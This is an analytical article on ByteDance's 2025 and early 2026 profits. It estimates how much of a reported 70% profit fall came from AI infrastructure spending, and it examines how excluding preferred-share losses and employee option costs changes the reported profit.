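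The most likely explanation is that the December figures used a third measure, perhaps one that left out more costs than the $42 billion does. Bloomberg's sources may also have been too optimistic, or have reported operating profit as net income. A similar figure was still current in February 2026, when investors who valued ByteDance at $550 billion expected a yearly profit of $48 billion, according to 钛媒体. The Information's later figure is the safer one to use for 2025 because it covers a completed year and matches the published profit for 2024, while the $50 billion was a forecast.

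## How much of the drop came from AI spending?

AI spending probably accounts for only a few billion dollars of the fall in ByteDance's 2025 profit. If the company had kept its first-half margin in the second half, it would have earned roughly $2 billion to $6 billion more, and AI spending was only one reason the margin fell. The preferred-share and option costs that Li Liang excluded reduced profit by an estimated $32 billion to $42 billion. The effect of AI is easier to see in the first half of 2026, when profit fell even though revenue grew by about 30%.

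### The case for AI

The people behind the 70% figure blamed heavy spending on chips, computing infrastructure and model development in the second half of 2025. Lv's source also mentioned the pressure to retain talent. Lv lists several of ByteDance's reported projects, including liquid-cooled server cabinets that each support 64 to 128 graphics processors, a system for training models on tens of thousands of processors, and work on optical chips. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff at the start of 2026 that AI was a bigger opportunity than personal computers or the web.

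This spending was large, and the company told shareholders to expect more in 2026. But most of the items on the list are equipment, whose cost is deducted from profit gradually as it depreciates.

### How much ByteDance spends on equipment

The best figure for ByteDance's 2025 capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as servers) comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported about 150 billion yuan, or $22 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). The company planned to spend 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion, in 2026, with more than half going to advanced chips. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025) gives the same totals and calls the 2026 plan preliminary.

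*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported on 9 May that the company had increased its 2026 capex plan by at least a quarter as memory chips became more expensive. An increase of that size would bring the December plan to at least 200 billion yuan, or about $29 billion. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing capex of as much as $70 billion, more than double the 2025 total.

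Bloomberg's sources may have had a slightly higher 2025 figure in mind, because $70 billion is more than triple $22 billion. An unsigned market summary, *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, puts the 2025 total at $25 billion. The summary is weak evidence, and the difference is too small to affect the estimates below, which use $22 billion.

In August ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). It had also discussed $100 billion for 2027 if economic and business conditions stayed good. In November, 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) cited people familiar with the company, who described a plan to invest up to $70 billion as a core part of its AI strategy. None of these reports shows how much ByteDance has spent in 2026.

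### When the spending reaches profit

The costs of salaries, electricity, marketing, rented computing and most research reduce profit in the period when the company incurs them. If ByteDance pays an engineer or rents a data centre's processors for October, the whole cost counts against October's profit.

A company records servers and buildings as assets when it buys them, then charges their cost to profit as depreciation over the years it expects to use them. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so uninstalled chips and half-built data centres do not yet reduce profit.

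Suppose a company buys $20 billion of servers evenly over the second half of 2025, switches each one on immediately and expects it to last five years. A full year's depreciation is $20 billion ÷ 5, or $4 billion. But by the end of December the average server has been running for only three months, so the charge for 2025 is a quarter of that, or $1 billion.

| | Cash paid ($ billion) | Charged to profit ($ billion) |
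|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1 |
| 2026 to 2029, each year | 0 | 4 |
| 2030 | 0 | 3 |

The company pays the full price in the first year but records 95% of it as an expense in later years. A rush of chip purchases late in 2025 is therefore a poor explanation for that year's collapse in profit, but we should expect it to weaken profits afterwards.

The next table uses the same method to estimate roughly how depreciation charges from ByteDance's reported spending plans would build up. It assumes that the company spends evenly through each year and that everything it buys lasts five years. Data-centre buildings last much longer, so the true charges are probably lower.

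| Depreciation on equipment bought in 2025 and 2026 ($ billion) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If ByteDance spends $29 billion in 2026 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| If it spends $70 billion in 2026 | 2 | 11 | 18 |

At the higher level of spending, the 2027 charge would equal more than 40% of the $42 billion that ByteDance reportedly earned in 2025, even without counting anything it buys in 2027.

### Could AI alone have cut profit by 70%?

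Press estimates had ByteDance's profit falling from $33 billion to less than $10 billion while revenue grew by 29%. At an unchanged margin, profit would have risen to about $43 billion. For AI spending alone to explain the drop, it would have had to add about $33 billion of costs in one year, beyond what ByteDance normally spends to support its sales.

That is more than the company's entire capital expenditure for 2025, which would have reduced that year's profit by only about $2 billion. The other $31 billion would have had to come from salaries, rented computing, electricity and similar costs. ByteDance spent $14.6 billion on research and development in 2021. It could hardly have added twice that amount to its running costs in a single year, mostly in six months, without anyone reporting hiring or computing rental on that scale.

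On the half-year figures, too, AI spending seems too small to explain the whole drop. Subtracting net profit from revenue gives total costs, including tax, of $70 billion to $72 billion in the first half of 2025 and $86 billion to $88 billion in the second. Costs rose by $14 billion to $17 billion between the two halves. Even if all of that increase had gone on AI, it would not have been enough to take profit from $33 billion to below $10 billion. Much of it must have been the ordinary cost of bringing in $15 billion more revenue.

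### Estimating the squeeze

A more realistic estimate starts from the margin. ByteDance's net margin was 22% to 24% in the first half of 2025 and 19% to 20% in the second. The squeeze is the profit it lost because the margin fell:

squeeze = second-half revenue × first-half margin − second-half profit

| | If first-half profit was $20.2 billion | If it was $22.0 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Second-half profit at the first-half margin | $23.6 billion | $25.7 billion |
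| Second-half profit implied by the reports | $21.8 billion | $20.0 billion |
| **Squeeze** | **$1.8 billion** | **$5.7 billion** |

This is between a twentieth and a fifth of the estimated cost of the excluded items. But the fall in profit depends on how much that cost *increased*. If the items already cost $26 billion in 2024, an increase of about $14 billion would have been enough to cause the fall, and the squeeze could be about two-fifths as large as that increase.

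Over the full year, the margin squeeze almost disappears because a strong first half nearly made up for the weaker second half. ByteDance's net margin was about 21% in both 2024 and 2025, and at exactly the 2024 margin it would have earned only about $0.6 billion more in 2025. The full-year comparison is arguably fairer, since the 70% figure also compares full years, and by that measure AI spending had almost no net effect.

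Neither estimate separates AI spending from other pressures on profit. Li attributed the lower operating margin partly to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce business, and the estimates include those lost profits too. ByteDance was also expanding into local services, such as restaurant deals, during a price war among Chinese food-delivery companies. 25号观察's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a commentary on ByteDance's results, estimates that the value of its local-services sales rose by 50% in 2025. Such growth can require heavy discounts and marketing.

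Profit gains elsewhere in the business would make the squeeze understate AI costs. For example, if AI added $9 billion of costs in the second half while TikTok's growing sales abroad improved profit by $5 billion, the squeeze would be only $4 billion. Yang's source said TikTok's e-commerce growth helped profitability, so some offset is likely.

AI spending and the costs Li excluded may partly overlap as explanations for the drop. ByteDance pays its AI researchers partly in options, so if the $42 billion leaves out option costs, it also leaves out some AI spending. The amount is probably modest. If 5,000 people each received options worth 130,000 yuan a month, the highest of the reported grants to the Seed research team, the cost would be about $1.1 billion a year.

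In May 2026, a month after the 70% report, Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance had earned roughly $50 billion in 2025. That total would put second-half profit at $28 billion to $30 billion and the margin at 26% to 28%, meaning it had not fallen. But Li admitted that the operating margin fell, so the $50 billion, like Bloomberg's December figures, is probably based on a different measure.

### A small squeeze can still change the percentage

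A few billion dollars matters much more if IFRS profit was already low. The table below adds the squeeze back to 2025 profit in two cases. The first assumes the excluded items cost nothing in 2024. The second uses the illustrative accounts in which they cost $26 billion in 2024 and $40 billion in 2025.

| | Excluded items cost nothing in 2024 | Excluded items cost $26 billion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
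| IFRS profit, 2024 | $33 billion | $7 billion |
| IFRS profit, 2025 | $9.9 billion | $2 billion |
| Change | Down 70% | Down 71% |
| 2025 profit with the squeeze added back | $12–16 billion | $4–8 billion |
| Change | Down 52–64% | Between down 43% and up 14% |

In the second case, ByteDance might have reported no fall if its first-half margin had lasted, so someone who had seen the accounts could honestly have said that AI spending made the difference. But it could only make the difference because the preferred shares and options had already removed most of the profit, leaving it close to zero. If the benchmark is instead the full-year 2024 margin, adding back $0.6 billion still leaves a fall of 63%.

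### The first half of 2026

The latest results reported by early December cover January to June 2026. ByteDance made a net profit of about $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage, on revenue of about $120 billion. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) attributes much of the 30% revenue growth to TikTok's advertising and e-commerce outside China.

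凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) cites The Information's figures for net margin, which was 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026. With the 2025 margin also at 21%, there were two falls, one in 2024 and another that began in late 2025. The first came before the spending that the April reports gave as the cause of the profit drop.

If ByteDance had kept its margin from the first half of 2025, it would have made $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its profit therefore fell short by $6 billion to $9 billion, compared with a shortfall of $2 billion to $6 billion in the second half of 2025. This increase is consistent with equipment being bought in 2025 and charged to profit later. On the assumptions used above, depreciation on equipment bought since the start of 2025 was $2 billion to $3 billion higher than a year earlier. The rest would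 have come from running costs, such as staff and rented computing, and from causes other than AI.

These results are better evidence about AI than the 70% figure. They include dollar amounts, so outsiders can calculate a margin. Revenue grew as fast as before, so a general slump in sales is an unlikely cause. The profit figure also probably excludes the large swings on preferred shares. On the same measure, ByteDance made more than $20 billion in the first half of 2025, but its IFRS profit for the whole year was probably below $10 billion. The half-year figures therefore seem to be on the same basis as the $42 billion figure.

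That is still an inference, because the reports of the first-half results don't state an accounting basis either. If the $20 billion includes gains or losses on preferred shares, a change in the company's valuation could have caused the fall, and the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of AI spending.

The Chinese business also slowed further. 25号观察 estimates that growth in ByteDance's domestic e-commerce sales fell from nearly 30% in 2025 to about 15% in the first half of 2026, and that growth in local services fell from 50% to about 30%. These are a commentator's estimates of sales on the platform, not of ByteDance's revenue, but they suggest that AI spending doesn't explain all of the pressure on profit.

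One-off items could have the opposite effect. In January, ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to a joint venture under American control, according to 董. 丁 (2026) reports in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* that ByteDance also sold its games company Moonton for $6 billion. If it booked a gain on either sale in the first half, its regular business did worse than the $20 billion suggests.

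### A $29.6 billion loan

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance sought a $20 billion bank loan, then raised the amount to $29.6 billion after lenders offered more than $30 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. Its previous international loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion. The new loan is officially for general corporate use, although 董 expects some of it to pay for AI infrastructure.

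Borrowing reduces profit only through interest, which would be about $1.2 billion a year on this loan at an illustrative rate of 4%. 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) reported that the banks were still dividing up the loan in early September, so its interest doesn't explain the weak first half.

The loan's interest rate is some evidence that ByteDance's business weakened by less than the 70% fall in profit. 丁 reports that ByteDance will initially pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars, compared with 0.85 points above it on its earlier offshore loan. Banks lending this much normally see the borrower's accounts, and they would be unlikely to offer a cheaper and much larger loan to a company whose business had just lost most of its earning power. But they may also have accepted a lower rate because they were short of other deals,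 since Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years.

ByteDance has yet to deduct much of the cost of this expansion from its profit. 金融界 reports that co-founder Zhang Yiming told AI staff that competing with the leading American laboratories would take until at least 2029 or 2030. Chip supply may slow the spending before then. 匆匆研报观察's *300亿预算搬家* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced processors in overseas data centres. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba plan to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips but haven't decided how much. Reuters' sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. If ByteDance replaces rented processors with its own servers, it will spread more of the cost over later years, so its profit could improve for a while even if it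 spends as much cash.

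## Are the excluded items real costs?

Employee stock options are a real cost of running ByteDance, because they pay for employees' work. The loss on preferred shares reflects little of how the business performed in a given year, but it comes from a claim that investors may one day be able to make the company pay. Li Liang excluded both items, and in Caixin's version of his post he said they did not reflect actual operations. That description fits the loss on preferred shares much better than the cost of options.

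### The loss on preferred shares

The loss on preferred shares uses no cash, grows with the company's success and normally stops when the company lists. These are strong reasons to leave it out when judging how much Douyin and TikTok earned. The loss also doesn't mean ordinary shareholders became poorer, since their stake gains value at the same time.

Still, the preferred investors own part of the company, so anyone who ignores the loss has to account for their stake some other way. The simplest is to divide profit by all the shares, including those the preferred investors would get on conversion. ByteDance's reported $42 billion for 2025, divided by roughly 1.65 billion shares, is about $25 a share. If half of those shares belong to preferred investors, an employee who divided the same profit by the ordinary shares alone would get $51 a share, which includes the investors' half of the profit.

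### When investors want their money back

Redemption rights can be expensive even if the company never pays in cash. In 2021, 22 investors put 38 billion yuan (about $5.9 billion) into Zhuhai Wanda, the commercial property management subsidiary of the Chinese property group Dalian Wanda. The private equity firm PAG provided almost half of the money. According to The Bamboo Works, the investors could ask Dalian Wanda to buy back their shares with a return of 8% a year if Zhuhai Wanda had not listed by 2023.

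Zhuhai Wanda did not list in time. With simple interest, Dalian Wanda would have owed the investors about 45 billion yuan by the end of 2023, and Caixin (2023) put the figure at more than 40 billion. Dalian Wanda was short of cash, so it negotiated. The investors' stake rose from 21.17% to 60%, which cut everyone else's from about 79% to 40%. According to the companies' announcement, carried by the Hong Kong private equity association HKVCA, the investors would reinvest the money Dalian Wanda owed them. The law firm Freshfields (2024), which advised on the final agreement, put the investment for the 60% at about $8.3 billion.

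Those prices imply that Zhuhai Wanda was worth about $28 billion in 2021 and $14 billion in 2024. Ordinary shareholders would have had to accept that loss. The investors with redemption rights could demand their money back instead, and the original owners gave up half their stake to avoid paying.

Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of Chinese private equity and venture capital deals include this kind of right, and that about two-thirds of those also make founders personally liable. The buyback price is usually the original investment plus 8% to 15% a year, according to the corporate governance institute ECGI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that more investors were demanding repayment because Chinese listings had nearly stopped. Luxin Capital, for example, sued the controlling shareholder of Shandong Inlarin Technology for failing to buy back its stake, according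 to *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights*.

Caixin (2024) cites a law firm's finding that courts side with investors in over 82% of buyback disputes, but that only 4.62% end with full repayment. Many companies that fail to list are presumably also too weak to pay. The obligation can still strongly affect the terms of a deal. According to Chambers, the biotech company I-Mab's 2024 restructuring included payment of up to $80 million and the cancellation of about $183 million in repurchase obligations.

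ByteDance is in a much stronger position than these companies, but its own redemption deadline falls in December 2026 unless it gets the extension it has proposed. What investors could then claim depends on the undisclosed redemption price:

- If investors can only get back their original money plus a fixed return, few would ask. They could sell their shares to someone else for far more. The liability in ByteDance's accounts would then be much larger than any likely redemption bill.
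- If the price follows the company's value, the liability is close to the actual bill. For investors who held half of a $400 billion company, that would be $200 billion, almost five times ByteDance's reported 2025 profit.

When the redemption price is fixed, redemption is a risk mainly if a company does badly, as Zhuhai Wanda did. The accounting loss is largest when a company does well, so a big loss on preferred shares is a poor sign that investors are about to demand cash. The redemption deadline and price would be more useful to know.

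### Paying employees with options

Companies have several arguments for leaving out option costs. An award settled in new shares uses no cash, and its recorded cost can change a lot from year to year for reasons that have little to do with the business. Companies also use different kinds of awards, which makes the companies hard to compare. In *Do contemporaneous share repurchases influence managers and analysts framing stock compensation?*, Laurion and Robinson (2025) found American companies giving reasons like these in their earnings announcements.

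Employees accept options in place of other pay. Suppose two companies each pay $100 for the same work, one entirely in cash and the other with $70 in cash and $30 in options. If both leave out option costs, the second appears to have spent $30 less. Yicai reported that Li had described options as part of the standard pay of ByteDance's AI researchers.

Options that a company settles in new shares also cost its owners. If it issues 1% more shares to employees every year, someone who owns 10% of the company today will own about 9% after ten years. The company can prevent this by buying back shares, but that takes cash. Laurion and Robinson quote two Morgan Stanley analysts who argue that such buybacks turn option costs into a cash expense, and that companies shouldn't add the expense back without acknowledging what the buybacks cost.

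The cash ByteDance pays can even exceed the expense it records. Suppose it had granted an employee a whole share in October 2021, valued it at its buyback price of $132, and accounted for it as equity-settled. Its total expense would have been $132. If it bought the share back in October 2026 at $241.35, it would pay 83% more than it had expensed, and the difference would never reduce its profit. Calling ByteDance's option costs "non-cash" is misleading because the company buys shares back so regularly.

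### Does leaving out option costs make profit more useful?

One test is whether profit better predicts the next year's profit with option costs deducted or left out. Barth, Gow and Taylor ran this test on 1,845 American companies in *Why Do Pro Forma and Street Earnings not Reflect Changes in GAAP?* (2012). From 2006, US rules required companies to deduct the full cost of employee options from profit. Before that, most had only disclosed it separately, so the researchers could calculate profit both ways for 1998 to 2005. They then checked which companies' managers, and which companies' analysts, left the cost out once the rule took effect.

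The table shows how much of the variation in next year's profit each version explained, after allowing for company size and the ratio of book value to market value.

| Companies | Profit without option costs | Profit with option costs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers left the cost out | 28.6% | **30.2%** |
| Managers counted it | **46.9%** | 45.6% |
| Analysts left the cost out | **36.2%** | 35.3% |
| Analysts counted it | 42.8% | **43.6%** |

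The version the analysts chose predicted better than the one the managers chose. Managers were also more likely to leave out option costs when those costs were large or volatile. The differences in predictive power are small, at most 1.5 percentage points, and the data are old. Still, these findings are a reason not to assume that a company leaves out option costs because profit is more informative without them.

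Laurion and Robinson compared buybacks with share-based pay in 7,188 annual results from 2010 to 2021, all from American companies where such pay was large and regular. In 34% of cases, the company spent at least as much on buybacks, after subtracting what employees paid to exercise options, as it recorded in share-based pay. Those companies left the pay out of an adjusted profit figure 54% of the time, compared with 68% for the others. Analysts were also about 40% less likely to follow managers in leaving it out when buybacks were that large.

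In the same study, companies with more share-based pay tended to have lower operating cash flow the following year once the researchers subtracted the cash spent on buybacks. Without that subtraction, their cash flow tended to be higher, which seems to support leaving share-based pay out. The researchers can't rule out that something else drives both the buybacks and the choice of profit measure. Their result still matters for ByteDance, because operating cash flow alone would miss much of what it pays its employees for their shares.

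Investors in listed companies don't seem to completely ignore option costs. *Gone but not forgotten* (Griffin and McInnis, 2025) examined more than 70,000 quarterly earnings announcements from 2003 to 2021. Texas McCombs' *Adjusted Earnings Don't Fool Investors* reports that a company's short-term share returns were 1 to 2 percentage points lower when its share-based pay rose unexpectedly, whether or not it excluded that pay from its adjusted profit.

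*Stock-based Compensation, Financial Analysts, and Equity Overvaluation* (Mohanram, White and Zhao, 2019), however, found that companies with more share-based pay had higher valuations and lower later returns, which suggests that investors had paid too much. Analysts who ignored this pay set price targets that were too high, while those who counted it set targets that were about right on average. Both findings can be true, since investors may react to a surprise increase while still underestimating the cost they already expect.

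The best evidence for adjusted profit comes from loss-making companies. Leung and Veenman (2018), in *Non-GAAP Earnings Disclosure in Loss Firms*, found that these companies' adjusted results predicted later performance well, while the expenses they excluded did not. That may apply to ByteDance's 2021 loss, but it is weaker support for excluding options in 2025, when the company reportedly made a profit.

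All of this research uses American listed companies, whose investors can look up the official profit and the share-based pay. Readers of Li's post couldn't look up either figure. The studies also don't test losses on preferred shares, which US GAAP mostly keeps out of net profit.

### Why didn't Li have to show his calculation?

If ByteDance were listed in the United States, it would have to show how any adjusted profit figure it published differed from the official one. The US regulator, the SEC, has required this since 2003 under Regulation G, which covers any public disclosure, including social media, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Companies must also explain why they use an adjusted figure and give the official one at least equal prominence in their filings, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Issues New C&DI On Use Of Non-GAAP Measures; Regulation G*.

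SEC staff also warn that an adjusted figure can mislead if it leaves out "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses", as quoted in Deloitte's *Appendix G — Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations*. Share-based pay is normal and recurring, so companies that leave it out rely heavily on the argument that it isn't cash. The rules let them exclude it even if they spend as much on buybacks as they grant in share-based pay.

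Hong Kong takes a similar approach. The exchange operator HKEX made the banks sponsoring a listing responsible for how applicants presented adjusted profit, in guidance it has since archived. After reviewing listed companies' 2018 annual reports, the exchange said that adjusted figures should be unbiased, clearly defined, consistent from year to year and no more prominent than official ones, according to the law firm Charltons. It also said companies should not describe a cost as unusual if it is likely to recur, unless they explain why, so calling option costs a one-off would be hard to justify.

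ByteDance isn't listed in either place, so these rules don't apply to it. IFRS does, and it is about to become stricter. A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. It defines operating profit, which companies have so far been able to calculate in different ways. It also covers "management-defined performance measures", which are profit figures that a company uses in public to give its own view of how it is doing. A company that uses one will have to reconcile it to the closest IFRS total in the audited notes to its accounts. According to IFRS Foundation (2024) slides, the reason is that investors find these figures useful but often can't see how companies calculate them.

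IFRS 18 would not have covered Li's post even if it had been in force, because the standard excludes social media posts and spoken remarks from its definition of public communications. It applies to private companies, but ByteDance could put a full reconciliation in its accounts without outsiders seeing it.

ByteDance's shareholder updates are a harder case. IFRS Foundation's *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026), a staff paper, considers a private company that shows adjusted profit to a small group of investors under a confidentiality agreement. The staff concluded that the company must judge whether this counts as public, and recommended leaving the standard unchanged. So ByteDance may be able to keep giving investors an adjusted figure without adding a reconciliation to its accounts. If it did add one, shareholders could check claims like Li's, as could employees if they received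 the notes to the accounts.

### Four profits from one set of accounts

The choice of what to leave out can turn a fall in profit into growth. This invented company has a much bigger loss on its preferred shares in year 2, and its option costs more than double:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 125 |
| Running costs, without options | −70 | −90 |
| Option costs | −6 | −13 |
| **Operating profit** | **24** | **22** |
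| Loss on preferred shares | −8 | −15 |
| Tax | −5 | −4 |
| **Net profit** | **11** | **3** |

Its managers could report any of these four results, ignoring any tax effect of the adjustments:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit as reported | 11 | 3 | −73% |
| Net profit without the preferred-share loss | 19 | 18 | −5% |
| Net profit without option costs either | 25 | 31 | +24% |
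| Operating profit | 24 | 22 | −8% |

Li's claim that profit grew without the two items would be true of this company. But all of that growth comes from excluding the cost of employees' options. Excluding only the preferred-share loss still leaves profit slightly down.

Each measure is useful for different questions:

| Measure | Employee with options | Lender | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit as reported | What was left after the preferred investors' claim grew? | Does the company still meet any loan terms tied to reported profit? | How much did the year add to the equity in the accounts? |
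| Without the preferred-share loss | Is the company earning more for each share, counting everyone's shares? | What is left to repay debt after tax and all pay? | What does the whole company earn? |
| Without option costs either | Could the company afford more buybacks? | Roughly how much could it pay before buybacks and new equipment? | What would it earn if options were free, before allowing for dilution? |
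| Operating profit | Is the business itself doing well? | Can the business cover its interest payments? | How does it compare with rivals that have different financing? |

A lender would also want to know when investors can redeem their shares, because a large redemption before the loan is due could use up the cash needed to repay it. None of the four measures includes that date.

The most useful missing figure for ByteDance is profit after option costs but before the loss on preferred shares. If the reported profits of $33 billion for 2024 and $42 billion for 2025 exclude both items, that measure of profit grew by $9 billion. Profit would still have grown with options counted as pay, unless option costs rose by $9 billion or more.

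Bigger grants alone seem unlikely to explain a $9 billion rise in option costs. If those costs had grown by 35%, like ByteDance's planned total bonus spending, they would have had to be about $26 billion in 2024, or a sixth of revenue, to rise by that much.

Remeasurement makes the answer less certain. If ByteDance's awards were cash-settled and covered the whole 20% of the company that employees reportedly own, and if the spring buyback prices match the values in its accounts, remeasurement would have cost about $7 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. This is an extreme case because employees already own some of those shares outright. But together with larger grants, an increase of that size could have used up the whole $9 billion.
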